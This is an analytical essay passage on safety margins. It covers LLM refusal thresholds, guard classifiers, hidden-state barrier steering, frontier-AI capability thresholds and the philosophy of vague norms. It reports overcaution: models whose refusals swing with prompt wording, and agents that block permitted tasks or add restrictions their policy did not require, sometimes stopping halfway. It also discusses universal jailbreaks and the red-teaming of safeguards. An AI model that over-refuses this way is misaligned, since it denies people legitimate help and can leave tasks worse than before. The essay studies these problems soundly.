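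Some of the paraphrases may have changed the meaning, because the researchers accepted variants with a similarity to the original prompt as low as 0.60, on a scale where identical texts score 1. They also kept only prompts that automatic safety filters had scored between 0.3 and 0.7, to stay close to the boundary. A model that accepts one such prompt and refuses a variant of it may sometimes be responding to a real difference between the two.

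Classifiers have the same problem. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six guard models, which score a language model's answers for safety. In one example, a guard gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", a score of 0.41, below the cut-off of 0.5.

Pinneri and Louizos counted how often at least one paraphrase of an answer fell on the other side of the cut-off from the original. This happened for fewer than 1% of the answers that a guard had scored as confidently safe, but for 36% to 75% of those it had scored as confidently unsafe, depending on the guard. The second group was probably small, so its percentages are rough. Still, an answer with a very low safety score can evidently be close to the boundary.

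The researchers then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. The average flip rate of the larger Llama Guard fell from 45% to 25%, and that of the larger Granite Guardian fell from 28% to 9%. Both also became about two percentage points more accurate on a separate test. When the researchers instead used the average of the paraphrases' scores as the common score, the guards became consistent partly by rating almost everything as safe.

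A developer could use the spread of a classifier's scores across paraphrases as an error model. If rewording typically shifts a score by 0.1, the developer could set the threshold far enough back to allow for that shift. This margin would cover the classifier's instability, but not uncertainty about whether the request is harmful.

The largest known effect of wording on refusals comes from a study of how models handle risk. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (November 2026), Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues gave models choices between a certain outcome and a gamble. In one task, the model chose between two frameworks for its own supervision. The first let it make a fixed number of decisions in every hundred without human review, and the second gave it an even chance of 80 or 10 such decisions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused the task in 89% of calls when the gamble came first and in 1% when the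 certain option came first.

Opus 5.5 refused 1% of calls when a choice was presented in one order and 89% when the same choice was presented in the other, although the order has no bearing on harm. Researchers who tested only one order would have missed this difference, and the average of 45% describes neither version. The model also refused up to a third of calls in some tasks that consisted only of numbers. Two earlier models from the same company, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, refused none of their roughly 18,000 calls each. The cause is unknown because the safety filter returns a refusal code without a reason, but Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the filter reacts to the wording.

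*RefusalBench* found a similar jump in refusals by another company's model. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the biology prompts in their standard form and 87% under one of four alternative framings.

### A barrier inside the model

If harmful and harmless text lie in different regions of a model's hidden states, a safety filter could keep the model in the harmless region, as it keeps a robot away from a wall. In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) built such a filter, called BarrierSteer, from control barrier functions. They treat the hidden state as the robot's position, and each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes moves that state.

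BarrierSteer learns a formula for harm from examples, because nobody can write one down the way an engineer can write down a robot's distance to a wall. Tran and colleagues run the model on requests and answers that people or automatic classifiers have labelled safe or unsafe, and record the hidden state at every token of each answer. They train a small neural network, b, to output at least zero on the safe states and at most −ε on the unsafe ones, where ε is a margin that keeps the two groups apart during training.

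While the model writes, the filter calculates b for each new hidden state. If b is below zero, the filter replaces the model's last step with the closest step u that satisfies

∇b·u + α·b ≥ 0,

where ∇b shows how b changes as the state moves, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that the state is a single number and b equals it. The previous token left b at 0.2, and the next one would take it to −0.5, a step of −0.7. With α = 1, the condition requires a step of at least +0.5, so the filter moves the state to 0.7 instead. With α = 2 it would move the state to 1.2. A larger α pushes harder towards the safe region but changes more of what the model would otherwise have written.

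A developer can train separate barriers for different rules, such as one against harm and one for privacy, and combine them. The combined barrier is a smoothed version of the smallest one:

B = −(1/κ)·ln(Σ e^(−κ·bₖ)).

The smoothing adds an extra margin. If K barriers all equal b, then B = b − (ln K)/κ, so B reaches zero while each barrier is still slightly positive. With four barriers and κ = 10, the extra margin is 0.14, and a larger κ shrinks it.

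By default, the filter acts only once b has fallen below zero, whereas the robot at the wall started to slow down a metre away. Tran and colleagues include a threshold that would make the filter act earlier, but set it to zero for simplicity.

The theory guarantees that the state stays where b is at least zero, if b is smooth enough and the state moves roughly as the filter assumes. Tran and colleagues say that the guarantee depends on whether b captures the intended idea of safety. b is learned from labelled examples. Each label applies to an entire answer, so if three harmless sentences precede a dangerous one, every token counts as unsafe in training. The filter also can't account for kinds of harm missing from the examples, just as the robot whose map omitted the glass panel could obey its barrier function and still break the glass.

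Tran and colleagues report that, across four families of models, BarrierSteer substantially reduced unsafe answers while largely preserving scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. It also avoided the over-refusal caused by methods that always push the hidden state in one fixed direction, and it calculated its corrections 58 to 79 times faster than the closest rival method. These results show that the learned barrier is useful on similar tests, but they don't verify the guarantee, which is about b, because the tests measured harm.

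### Cheaper caution

The simplest way to reduce over-refusal is to train the model on examples from both sides of the boundary. López-Ávila and colleagues generated pairs of prompts on the same topic, one asking for manipulation and the other making a legitimate request. They trained a model to refuse the first and answer the second, then tested it on 1,539 new pairs.

Refusals of the harmless prompts fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. The model mistakenly refused 443 fewer prompts and answered 64 more that it should have refused. If harmful and harmless requests are equally common near the boundary, the change is an improvement as long as a harmful answer is less than about seven times as bad as a mistaken refusal. If only one request in ten is harmful, the limit rises to about 62 times. Few people would put instructions for making weapons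 below either limit, but some would put political persuasion below them.

In another comparison, refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% when the harmless examples used answers the model had written itself instead of answers from other models. The main experiments all used one small model and one topic, and the researchers generated the test pairs by the same method as the training pairs.

A developer can also replace refusal with partial help. OpenAI introduced this approach, which it calls safe completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier training had mostly taught models to judge the request and then either help fully or refuse. Safe-completion training scores the answer instead. It penalises answers that break the company's safety policy, more heavily for worse breaches, and rewards other answers for being useful. The shopkeeper might then learn shoplifters' common methods and how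 to spot them, but not how to defeat a particular security tag.

Partial help reduces the loss from a safety margin, so the developer can use a wider one. If an outline gives the shopkeeper 70% of the value of a full answer, the loss is 0.3c instead of c. The robot that slowed down near the wall had much the same advantage over one that stopped completely. However, someone must decide how much detail is too much, which is just as vague as deciding which requests are harmful. An answer with undisclosed omissions could also mislead a user who relies on it.

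Better classifiers reduce both errors. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report their own figure of a 0.05% refusal rate on production traffic, or one request in 2,000. If a harmful answer were a thousand times as bad as a mistaken refusal, a classifier in the simple model above would reach this rate with a gap of about 6.6 between its average scores.

### When an agent stops halfway

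Language models increasingly work as agents, which use tools to read files, send messages and change databases. A refusal in a chat leaves the user where they started, but an agent that refuses to act can leave things worse than before. For example, an agent moving a clinic's patient records to a new system might delete the old copies, notice that the records contain medical details, and refuse to write the new ones. If an accountant asks an agent to stop a faulty payment run and it refuses because the request involves other people's money, the payments continue, just as infections developed in Texas while doctors waited.

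Refusing when in doubt is a sensible margin only if refusing does little damage. If a request has probability q of being harmful, refusing is better when q·L is greater than (1 − q)·c, where L is the damage from helping with a harmful request and c is the damage from refusing a harmless one. If L = 1,000c, refusing is better whenever q exceeds about 0.1%. If L = c, the cut-off is 50%. The cut-off may be even higher for the accountant's request.

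*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) measured over-refusal in agents on more than 2,500 simulated tasks in fields such as finance and software operations. Each task has a written policy on what the agent may do, and evaluators check the record of the agent's actions against it. The policy removes much of the vagueness about what is permitted, because it states, for example, whether a manager's approval is still valid. The paper sorts outcomes into safe completions, correct refusals, unsafe completions, over-refusals and tasks that ended without a clear result. An outcome counts as an over-refusal if the task was permitted but the agent prevented or seriously impaired it by refusing or by adding restrictions the policy did not require.

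The over-refusal rate was 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for Mistral Large 3, the highest of the 13 models. These rates count lost tasks but exclude any damage an agent does by stopping partway. The tasks lasted 14.7 turns on average, so even a small chance of wrongly stopping on each turn adds up. An agent that wrongly stops on 0.5% of turns, independently each time, fails about 7% of its tasks, and one that stops on 2.7% of turns fails a third of them. A developer who tested only single turns might find both agents acceptable.

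In Asif and colleagues' figures, models that over-refused more also tended to produce more unsafe completions, with a rank correlation of about 0.87. The OR-Bench result would suggest the opposite. Mistral Large 3 was worst on both measures, with 58% unsafe completions, and GPT-5.6 Sol was best on both, with 2%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the main exception, with few unsafe completions but more over-refusals than most models that were similarly safe.

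This is probably because these models differ more in how well they follow the policy than in how cautious they are, which puts them in different rows of the classifier table. An agent that loses track of who approved what will sometimes refuse a permitted action and sometimes carry out a forbidden one. Mistral Large 3 hardly ever refused biology prompts in *RefusalBench*, so its 33% here probably reflects confusion rather than caution, and raising its threshold would not help much.

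### How users react to refusals

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, asked 599 people to rate a series of 18 answers from an AI system. Some answers were correct, some were false but plausible, and in most groups some were refusals. Participants were most satisfied with the correct answers, less with the false ones, and least with the refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones.

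In these refusals, the system said it was unable to answer and did not cite safety. In some groups, it also explained that it had found too little or conflicting information. Users may react differently to refusals on ethical grounds, but an earlier study that Nahar and colleagues cite found that users also rated those well below ordinary answers. Another study found that people disliked brief refusals more than informative ones.

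Explaining refusals raised participants' satisfaction only when refusals were rare, so a developer who keeps a wide safety margin can't make up for it with politer wording. Training the model on users' ratings will also favor confident false answers over honest refusals. Participants did not think a system that sometimes refused gave more accurate answers than one that never did.

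## Safety margins on AI capability thresholds

A language model might help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or it might take over much of the work of AI research. Developers therefore set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, such as identity checks on users or tighter security around the model's files. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the safety policies of twelve companies and lists capability thresholds first among their shared elements.

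A developer rarely knows exactly how far a model is from a capability threshold. Tests can miss abilities, and users may get more out of a model after release than the testers did before it.

### A margin of no stated size

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to use a safety margin. Developers sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the code's safety chapter applies to the most powerful models.

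Under Measure 4.1, a developer must define measurable tiers of model capability for each serious risk, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The developer then uses the tiers, with a "safety margin", to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, it may continue developing or selling the model only if it decides the risk is acceptable.

The margin must be "appropriate" for the risk and account for three kinds of uncertainty. The source of the risk may change, for example because the model gains abilities after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, for example because testers did not draw out everything the model can do (under-elicitation). The safeguards may fail because people get around them or switch them off.

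Measure 4.1 contains no number, formula or target probability for the margin. Developers may describe a risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of as a probability. A developer that estimates a 0.1% chance of disaster can allow for a threefold error by asking whether 0.3% would still be acceptable, but if it rates the risk "moderate", the smallest margin it can add is a whole grade.

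Measure 7.2 of the Code requires the developer to report details of its margins to the EU's AI Office, along with the conditions under which the case for going ahead would no longer hold. The Code also lists what the margin is for, whereas engineers never agreed on the purpose of the aircraft safety factor of 1.5.

### Load, strength and calculation

The uncertainties on this list resemble those that building codes cover with partial factors. The model's abilities are like the load on a beam, because the safeguards have to withstand them and they can grow, as traffic on a bridge does. The safeguards are like the beam's strength, and the tests are like the engineer's calculations, which may be biased.

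For the load, developers have the beginnings of an error model. They can track how test scores rise from one model to the next, and the Code calls for estimates of when they will pass the next tier, which they may give as a range of dates or a probability distribution. They have only a few years of data, whereas wind codes are based on decades of it.

Repeating a test with different tasks shows how much the score varies by chance, but not how much ability the testers failed to draw out. Those failures mostly lead to underestimates, since poor prompting makes a model look weaker than it is. The Code suggests looking at how accurate similar assessments were in the past. A developer could compare the scores it measured before a release with the best results that users later got from the same model, much as engineers can check a wind code against weather-station records.

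The error model is weakest for the safeguards because, unlike a beam, they face opponents looking for weak spots. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies' safety policies, suggests as one condition that thousands of hours of attempts should fail to find a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that defeats the safeguards on almost any question. By the arithmetic used for drones, 3,000 hours without finding one show with 95% confidence that such testers find fewer than one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, attackers who spend 100,000 hours trying could still find up to 100. Real attackers may also be more skilled than the testers, and one who succeeds can tell the others.

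An AI developer may have to compare abilities measured in test scores with safeguards measured in hours of resistance, and no accepted method converts one into the other. A building engineer can combine the uncertainties in load and strength because both are forces.

### Checks at every fourfold rise

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic fully assessed a model when its "effective compute" was at least four times that of the last model it had fully assessed. Effective compute includes gains from better algorithms, so a model that performs as well as one trained with four times the computing power counts as a fourfold increase. Six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting also triggered an assessment. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no way to measure their effect.

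The margin must be at least as large as the gap between checks, which the fourfold trigger sets, just as a drone's buffer must include the distance it covers before the pilot reacts. Suppose a threshold lies at ten times the effective compute of the last model tested. The developer's model is below the threshold at the next check, at four times, but already past it at the following check, at sixteen times. To prevent this, the developer must apply the stronger safeguards to any model within a factor of four of the threshold, which here means anything above 2.5 times. With checks at every doubling, which METR's template suggests for its lighter tests, the cut-off would be 5 times.

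Anthropic allowed for this partly by judgement. A full assessment had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available techniques. It included "headroom" in case someone improved or stole the model in the following months, but Anthropic called these effects very difficult to estimate. If a model was just below a threshold, a senior official could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step, much like the filter that slows a robot near a wall.

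In practice, nobody knew the value that the example set at ten. One of the thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and no formula predicts that ability from effective compute. Anthropic therefore also used a lower checkpoint that it could test, the ability to complete a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. A model that failed this test was safely below the threshold for AI research.

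If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it treated the model as having crossed it. This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer and creates a margin whose size depends on the evidence. The better the company's tests, the closer a model can come to the threshold before the company has to act.

### A calendar instead of a ratio

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 no longer uses the fourfold rise to time assessments. The company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those already analysed, or when it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

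A safety margin set as a fixed number of months shrinks when progress speeds up. The policy's example of normal progress is a ninefold rise in effective compute per year, or threefold in six months, which is close to the old trigger. Under the policy, the threshold for automated AI research is also crossed if AI doubles the speed of progress, which in the same example means an 81-fold rise per year, or ninefold in six months. The extra analysis for significantly more capable models can close this gap, but only if someone at the company decides that a model is "significantly" more capable.

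The company also changed what it commits to do when a model reaches a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the rewritten policy dropped the commitment to pause but did not weaken any existing safeguards. Anthropic argues that pausing unilaterally could let developers with weaker protections set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. A safety margin gives early warning, which helps only if the developer uses the extra time to act, so a smaller commitment at the threshold also makes the margin less useful.

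Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, sets an "alert threshold" below each critical capability level. The alert threshold is meant to give warning if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The gap between the two levels is called a "safety buffer". If faster progress makes the buffer inadequate, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold. The framework does not state how large the buffer is.

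Google may also move the alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the risks remain acceptable and the model is still distant from the critical level. Network Rail similarly changes bridge signs whose margin has grown, but it uses a measured clearance and a fixed rule, while Google's staff have to judge whether the model is "distant". A threshold that a company can move after a model reaches it gives outsiders little assurance unless the company publishes its reasons.

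Google gives a useful reason to keep a larger safety margin for misuse than for AI research. Criminals may put far more effort into getting dangerous help from a model than Google's testers did, so tests for misuse need to be conservative. Google expects no outsider to try much harder than it does to use its models for AI research, and it can observe how much they speed up its own work.

### An eight-hour tier

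In METR's August 2025 template, a model reaches the cyberattack tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. The AI research tier uses the same eight-hour figure. The section on margins gives no numbers. It repeats the Code's three kinds of uncertainty and states that margins will be appropriate. METR offers the template as an example for developers to adapt and warns that its safeguards may not be enough.

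METR also measures models' time horizons, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In 2026 it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The whole interval lies above eight hours, so if the tasks resembled the ones in the tier, the model had passed it and no margin remained.

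The interval is more useful for working out when a developer should have acted. It runs from the estimate divided by 1.9 to the estimate multiplied by 3.4, so the error is better expressed as a ratio than in hours. If a model with a lower measured horizon had the same relative error, its true horizon could be 3.4 times the measured one. To keep that upper end below eight hours, the developer would have to treat the tier as reached at a measured horizon of 8 / 3.4, or about 2.3 hours.

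Users may also improve the model's results after the test, with better prompts or tools. The table shows the measured horizon at which the developer would have to act, depending on both effects:

| True horizon may exceed the measured one by a factor of | No later gains | Later gains of 50% | Later gains of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 2 | 4.0 hours | 2.7 hours | 2.0 hours |
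| 3.4 | 2.3 hours | 1.6 hours | 1.2 hours |

The bottom row is probably too cautious for short horizons. METR wrote "at least" because its test has few tasks long enough to measure a horizon of 16 hours or more, and a model with a two-hour horizon would get a narrower interval. The table also adds up worst cases, but it leaves out any ability that METR's testers failed to draw out.

The drawback of this margin is that the developer applies safeguards before the model needs them. If horizons doubled every four months, a developer using a factor of 3.4 would act about seven months early. For the cyberattack tier, that would mean seven months of identity checks for people who want advanced hacking help, along with monitoring and filtering.

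In November 2025 METR added a second cyber tier at 40 hours and raised the AI research tier from 8 hours to 40. An estimated horizon of 16 hours has a safety factor of 2.5 against a 40-hour tier, compared with 1.5 for an aircraft wing. But the estimate's uncertainty interval extends to 55 hours. If the interval covers 95% of the probability and the upper errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the true horizon has about a 7% chance of exceeding 40 hours. The real chance is higher because the 16-hour estimate was a minimum.

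METR raised its tier for AI research by a factor of five, which is more than the factor of 3.4 by which a model's time horizon might exceed its estimate. The two versions are not quite equivalent, because the November one also requires stronger security. But a developer that had carefully set its trigger at 2.3 hours in August would have needed to reset it to about 12 hours in November. A better test would not have prevented this, because METR had revised the tier rather than its estimate of any model.

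The number of hours is also only a proxy for harm. METR notes in the template that test scores do not translate clearly into the ability to do real-world damage. It measures time horizons mostly on software tasks, and a model might do better or worse at hacking. A margin can guard against errors in measuring a model's time horizon, but its size should also depend on how far the eight-hour threshold may be from the point where a model becomes dangerous, and nobody has an error model for that.

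### "Significantly increases the likelihood"

The template defines its tier for chemical and biological weapons qualitatively, and a model reaches it if its guidance "significantly increases the likelihood" that non-experts succeed in making or using a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. Anthropic's 2026 threshold covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and Google's covers help that causes additional expected harm "at severe scale".

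Suppose an ideal study showed that a model raised a novice's chance of success from exactly 2% to exactly 3%. That is a 50% relative increase, or one more success in every hundred attempts. Experts could disagree about whether this is significant, and a larger study would not settle the disagreement. By contrast, two people who agreed on the measurement for the eight-hour tier would agree on whether the model had passed.

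A developer could make "significantly" exact by setting a number, such as a doubling of the chance of success, and then keep a margin from it. Under its template, METR instead presumes that any model with biology test scores similar to those of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think has reached the tier, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study with novices, shows otherwise. METR pointed out that the developers of those three models had already introduced stronger safeguards because the models might have reached a similar threshold.

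This makes the tier measurable, as the Code requires, but it builds other companies' caution into the boundary. Those developers acted because they could not rule out that their models were dangerous, so their scores may lie well below the point where a model gives significant help. A developer who keeps another margin below the scores adds its own caution to theirs. The protection from the two margins together depends on where the dangerous level lies, which the scores do not show.

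## When a margin carries over to a vague norm

A developer who adds safeguards once a model's biology scores match those of three earlier models keeps a margin that nobody can convert into a distance from harm. The designer of a wing can at least state what the 1.5 is a ratio of. The cases differ in several other ways too:

| Case | What people don't know | Unit of distance | How they size the margin | Cost | What it misses | What a failure teaches |
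|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low bridge | The truck's height, the bridge's clearance | Centimetres | Error curve weighed against the cost of a strike | Detours | Drivers who never measured | The damage shows that the load was too high, and roughly by how much |
| Wings and beams | Loads and strength | A ratio, or standard deviations | Past success, later calibrated probabilities | Weight and material | Fatigue, gross errors | A test gives the load at which the part broke |
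| Drone flights | Position, reaction time, behaviour after a fault | Metres | Sum of assumed worst cases | Flying space | Fly-aways, faults that also disable the geofence | A flight log gives the overshoot |
| Robot safety filters | Errors in the model and the sensors | Change in h per second | Bound on the error, or learning from each step | Speed, narrow passages | Obstacles missing from h | Each step gives the size of the error |
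| Following distance | Both cars' braking, what care requires | Metres | Formula with assumed braking | Road capacity | Courtesy, loose loads | A crash tests the assumed braking, but not the standard of care |
| Vague laws | How a court will read the words | Often none | Lawyers' judgement | Lawful speech, timely treatment | Harm from the caution itself | A conviction settles one act, and excess caution leaves no record |
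| Requests to a language model | Who is asking, what counts as harm | A classifier's score | Threshold that balances two errors | Refusals of harmless requests | New wordings and new kinds of harm | Testers can count errors, but only against somebody's labels |
| AI capability thresholds | The model's abilities, the dangerous level | Test scores, hours, effective compute | Judgement, fixed steps or dates | Safeguards that come early | The gap between test scores and real harm | Very little so far, and a failure could be a catastrophe |

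In the top four rows, a failure usually yields a measurement that engineers use to build their error models. The A380 wing, for example, broke 3% short of its required load. A careful person learns from a conviction only that one act was over the line, not whether a slightly milder one would have been fine. People learn even less from excess caution, because no court rules on a lecture that a teacher decided not to give.

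### Four premises

Someone who wants to keep an engineer's margin from a word such as "reasonable" relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The norm has a boundary, or at least a range of admissible sharpenings.
2. Its cases form an order from safer to less safe, so that anything on the safer side of an acceptable case is also acceptable.
3. There is a known limit to how far the boundary may lie from the best estimate.
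4. Moving to the safer side breaks no other norm.

If all four premises are true, a large enough margin guarantees compliance. If the estimated boundary is b and the largest possible error is e, anyone who stays at b − e or further back is on the acceptable side, even if the boundary is as close as it can be. By the last premise, the extra distance causes no trouble elsewhere. If the error has a probability curve instead of a limit, the curve gives the probability of compliance.

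All four premises hold for the truck driver at the low bridge. The bridge has a clearance, a lower truck is always safer, a survey is accurate to within a few centimetres, and turning back is lawful. With a vague norm, each premise has to be defended separately.

### A line nobody can find

In *Theories of vagueness and theories of law*, Silk (2019) repeats a puzzle about a rule against driving on bald tyres. A new tyre is not bald, and a tyre that is not bald doesn't become bald by losing one molecule of rubber. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that no tyre ever goes bald, so nobody can break the rule.

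The conclusion is absurd, so something in the reasoning must be wrong. Timothy Williamson rejects the claim about single molecules because he thinks tyres, like heads, have a sharp cut-off that nobody can find, a view called epistemicism. If he is right, "careless", "late" and "harmful" all have exact boundaries, which is a stronger claim than the argument requires.

Many people find this incredible. In an LSE interview, *Thinking precisely about vagueness* (2014), Anna Mahtani, who wrote her doctoral thesis on objections to the view, gives two reasons. First, it is hard to see what could put the boundary of "bald" at 2,465 hairs and not 2,466. British tax law has an exact boundary for heavy goods vehicles, at 3,500 kg, but somebody chose that number. Second, it is odd that people can't find the boundaries of their own words. As children, Mahtani and her brother invented the word "sprinkle"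 for dry sand that runs through the fingers. On Williamson's view, a single drop of water turns sprinkle into something else, and even the inventors of the word cannot know which drop.

Mahtani also gives a reason to take the view seriously. If someone is neither bald nor not bald, then he is not bald and also not not bald, which is a contradiction. Those who deny that there is a boundary have to explain away this contradiction, and she thinks the rival theories have problems at least as serious.

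Williamson explains our ignorance with a margin-for-error principle, which says that someone who knows something in one case avoids false belief in all sufficiently similar cases. In Mahtani's example, a reader guesses how many words are on a web page. The reader may know that there are between 1,000 and 3,000, but a guess of exactly 1,742 would not be knowledge even if it were correct, because the writer could have added a word without the reader noticing.

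The truck driver's margin has the same form. Suppose the tape is never off by more than 7 cm. A driver who reads 3.93 m can know that the truck fits under the 4.00 m bridge, because it would fit even if the tape were off by the full 7 cm. At a reading between 3.93 m and 4.00 m, such as 3.95 m, the truck may well fit, but the driver doesn't know it.

The late phone call is different, because the caller knows that it is exactly 9:40. Williamson, in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, distinguishes two ways a true sentence such as "Jack is bald" could easily have been false. Jack could have had more hair, or he could have had the same hair while people used "bald" a little more strictly. Williamson traces our ignorance in borderline cases to the second possibility. The meaning of a vague word depends on how people use it, and a small, unnoticed change in use would have moved the boundary.

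Mahtani explains what this implies in *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?*. A claim is definitely true if it is true under every interpretation that could easily have been the right one without anyone noticing the difference. Suppose that "late" in the household's rule begins at 9:50, but small differences in how the family talks could have put it anywhere from 9:35 to 10:05. A call at 9:40 is then not late, but the caller can't know that. A call at 9:30 is definitely not late. Even with an accurate clock, the caller leaves a margin because "late" could easily have meant something slightly different, so the margin is between interpretations of the word rather than between situations.

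If the family agreed on ten o'clock, this margin would disappear, and the caller would need to allow only for the clock being wrong.

Mahtani has two objections to Williamson's explanation. In *Williamson on inexact knowledge* (2008), she argues that margin-for-error principles don't hold for all inexact knowledge, because they fail when the quantity is the same in all similar cases. Suppose a hiker correctly guesses that a mountain is 2,311 m high. The mountain could not easily have been a metre taller, so if the hiker would also have made the same guess in similar cases, the guess is true in all of them. It passes the test although the hiker doesn't know the height. Engineers avoid this problem because they ask how far a measurement could be from the truth, whether or not the bridge could easily have been lower.

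Mahtani's other objection concerns the claim that meanings shift easily. Williamson argues that if vague words had exact boundaries, we should expect not to know where they are. Mahtani replies in the interview that people who find exact boundaries incredible would expect such boundaries, if they existed, to be stable.

Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, grant for most of the paper that vague words have exact cut-offs. They argue against the principle that people know something only if they could not easily have expressed a false belief with the same words. They describe cases in which beliefs fail this test but still count as knowledge. They add that even if the principle were correct, it would not show that the cut-offs are unknowable.

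These objections don't undermine the first premise for anyone who already accepts hidden boundaries, but they cast doubt on the size of the margin. If our ignorance doesn't come from how easily a word's meaning could have shifted, the caller can't use the range from 9:35 to 10:05 to decide how far to stay from the boundary, and would need another account to work out the distance.

### Obeying every sharpening

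One can also defend the first premise without assuming a hidden boundary. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, treats vagueness as a gap in meaning. He invents a word, "nice", with only two rules. A number above 15 is nice, and a number below 13 is not. The rules don't cover 13, 14 and 15, and there is no further fact to discover about whether those numbers are nice.

Fine proposes that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, meaning every acceptable way of making it precise. It is false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise it is neither, a view called supervaluationism. Someone who has to pick a "nice" number can pick 16, which is nice on every sharpening, and be certain of complying without deciding whether 14 is nice.

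The same reasoning works for a rule such as "reply within a reasonable time". Suppose its admissible sharpenings run from 2 days to 5. A reply within 2 days satisfies all of them. If Williamson is right and there is an exact boundary somewhere in that range, a reply within 2 days also falls within it, so both theories lead to the same deadline.

Replying even sooner protects only against ordinary errors such as slow post. If letters take up to a day to arrive, a careful person posts the reply by the end of the first day. This extra day is an engineer's margin, and its size could be set from delivery records. The three days between the shortest and longest sharpenings of "reasonable" come from the word's vagueness, so delivery records would not reduce them.

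Someone who believes in a hidden boundary may prefer to risk replying late. Suppose the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 5 days. If each day of delay is worth c and a late reply carries a penalty of L, every day after the second adds a third of L to the expected penalty, so waiting is worthwhile only if L is less than 3c. A supervaluationist sees no hidden fact to bet on, because it is neither true nor false that a 3-day reply is in time. But they can still bet on what a court would decide, and if judges' rulings are spread evenly over the range, the calculation is the same. Silk argues that the choice between theories of vagueness matters less in legal philosophy than most writers assume, and in this example it does not change when a careful person replies.

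List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, describe a 19th-century court case in New York about whether whale oil was fish oil. An inspector of fish oil demanded $75 for inspecting three casks of whale oil. The defendant replied that whales are mammals, but lost because the court went by the everyday use of "fish". A cautious defendant could have paid the $75 and complied on either reading of the word, without deciding which was right.

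Satisfying most sharpenings would be easier than satisfying all of them, but majority verdicts can be inconsistent. Suppose a company promises a "prompt and polite" reply and three inspectors judge the same letter. One finds it prompt and polite, another prompt but rude, and the third polite but late. Two of the three think it is prompt and two think it is polite, but only one thinks it is both. If the company relied on the majority for each word, it would conclude that it had kept its promise, even though most of the inspectors think it broke it.

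List and colleagues treat each sharpening as a voter and ask how to combine the votes on every sentence into one overall verdict. They impose five conditions:

- The method works for any set of consistent verdicts.
- Whatever follows logically from sentences that are true overall is also true overall.
- If all the sharpenings agree on everything, their verdict stands.
- The overall verdict on a sentence depends only on the verdicts on that sentence.
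- Every sharpening can make a difference in some situation.

They prove that supervaluationism is the only method that meets all five conditions. If every sentence must also be either true or false, no method meets them all. If we keep that requirement but drop the condition that every sharpening can make a difference, a single sharpening decides whether each sentence is true. This matches Williamson's view that one sharpening is correct and nobody knows which. The theorem explains why these two theories keep coming up, but it can't show which is right, since a philosopher may reject any of the conditions.

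According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, Fine himself challenged the logical possibility of a borderline case in 2020. If there are no borderline cases, we cannot say that the rule leaves a 3-day reply unsettled, and the definition of a sharpening needs repair. A reply within 2 days is still clearly in time.

Supervaluationism also gives no verdict on people inside the range, although a judge has to decide for or against them. But the argument depends only on the claim that everyone on the safe side of the whole range complies.

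### Which way is safer?

Replies are easy to order, because a shorter wait is always at least as safe as a longer one, even where the rule doesn't settle whether either reply is in time. On every sharpening, if a reply after 4 days is in time, so is a reply after 3. Fine calls such logical links between unsettled sentences penumbral connections. In one of his examples, a blob is on the border between pink and red. Whether it is pink is unsettled, and so is whether it is red, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no sharpening makes it both. So the second premise can be true of borderline cases without any boundary among them.

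However, the order may depend on the rule's purpose. Silk asks whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers skateboards. If lawmakers wanted to reduce pollution, a skateboard is about as harmless as a pram. If they wanted to prevent accidents on crowded paths, it may be worse than a parked car. A cautious visitor who knows only the wording cannot tell whether the skateboard or the parked car is further from the line.

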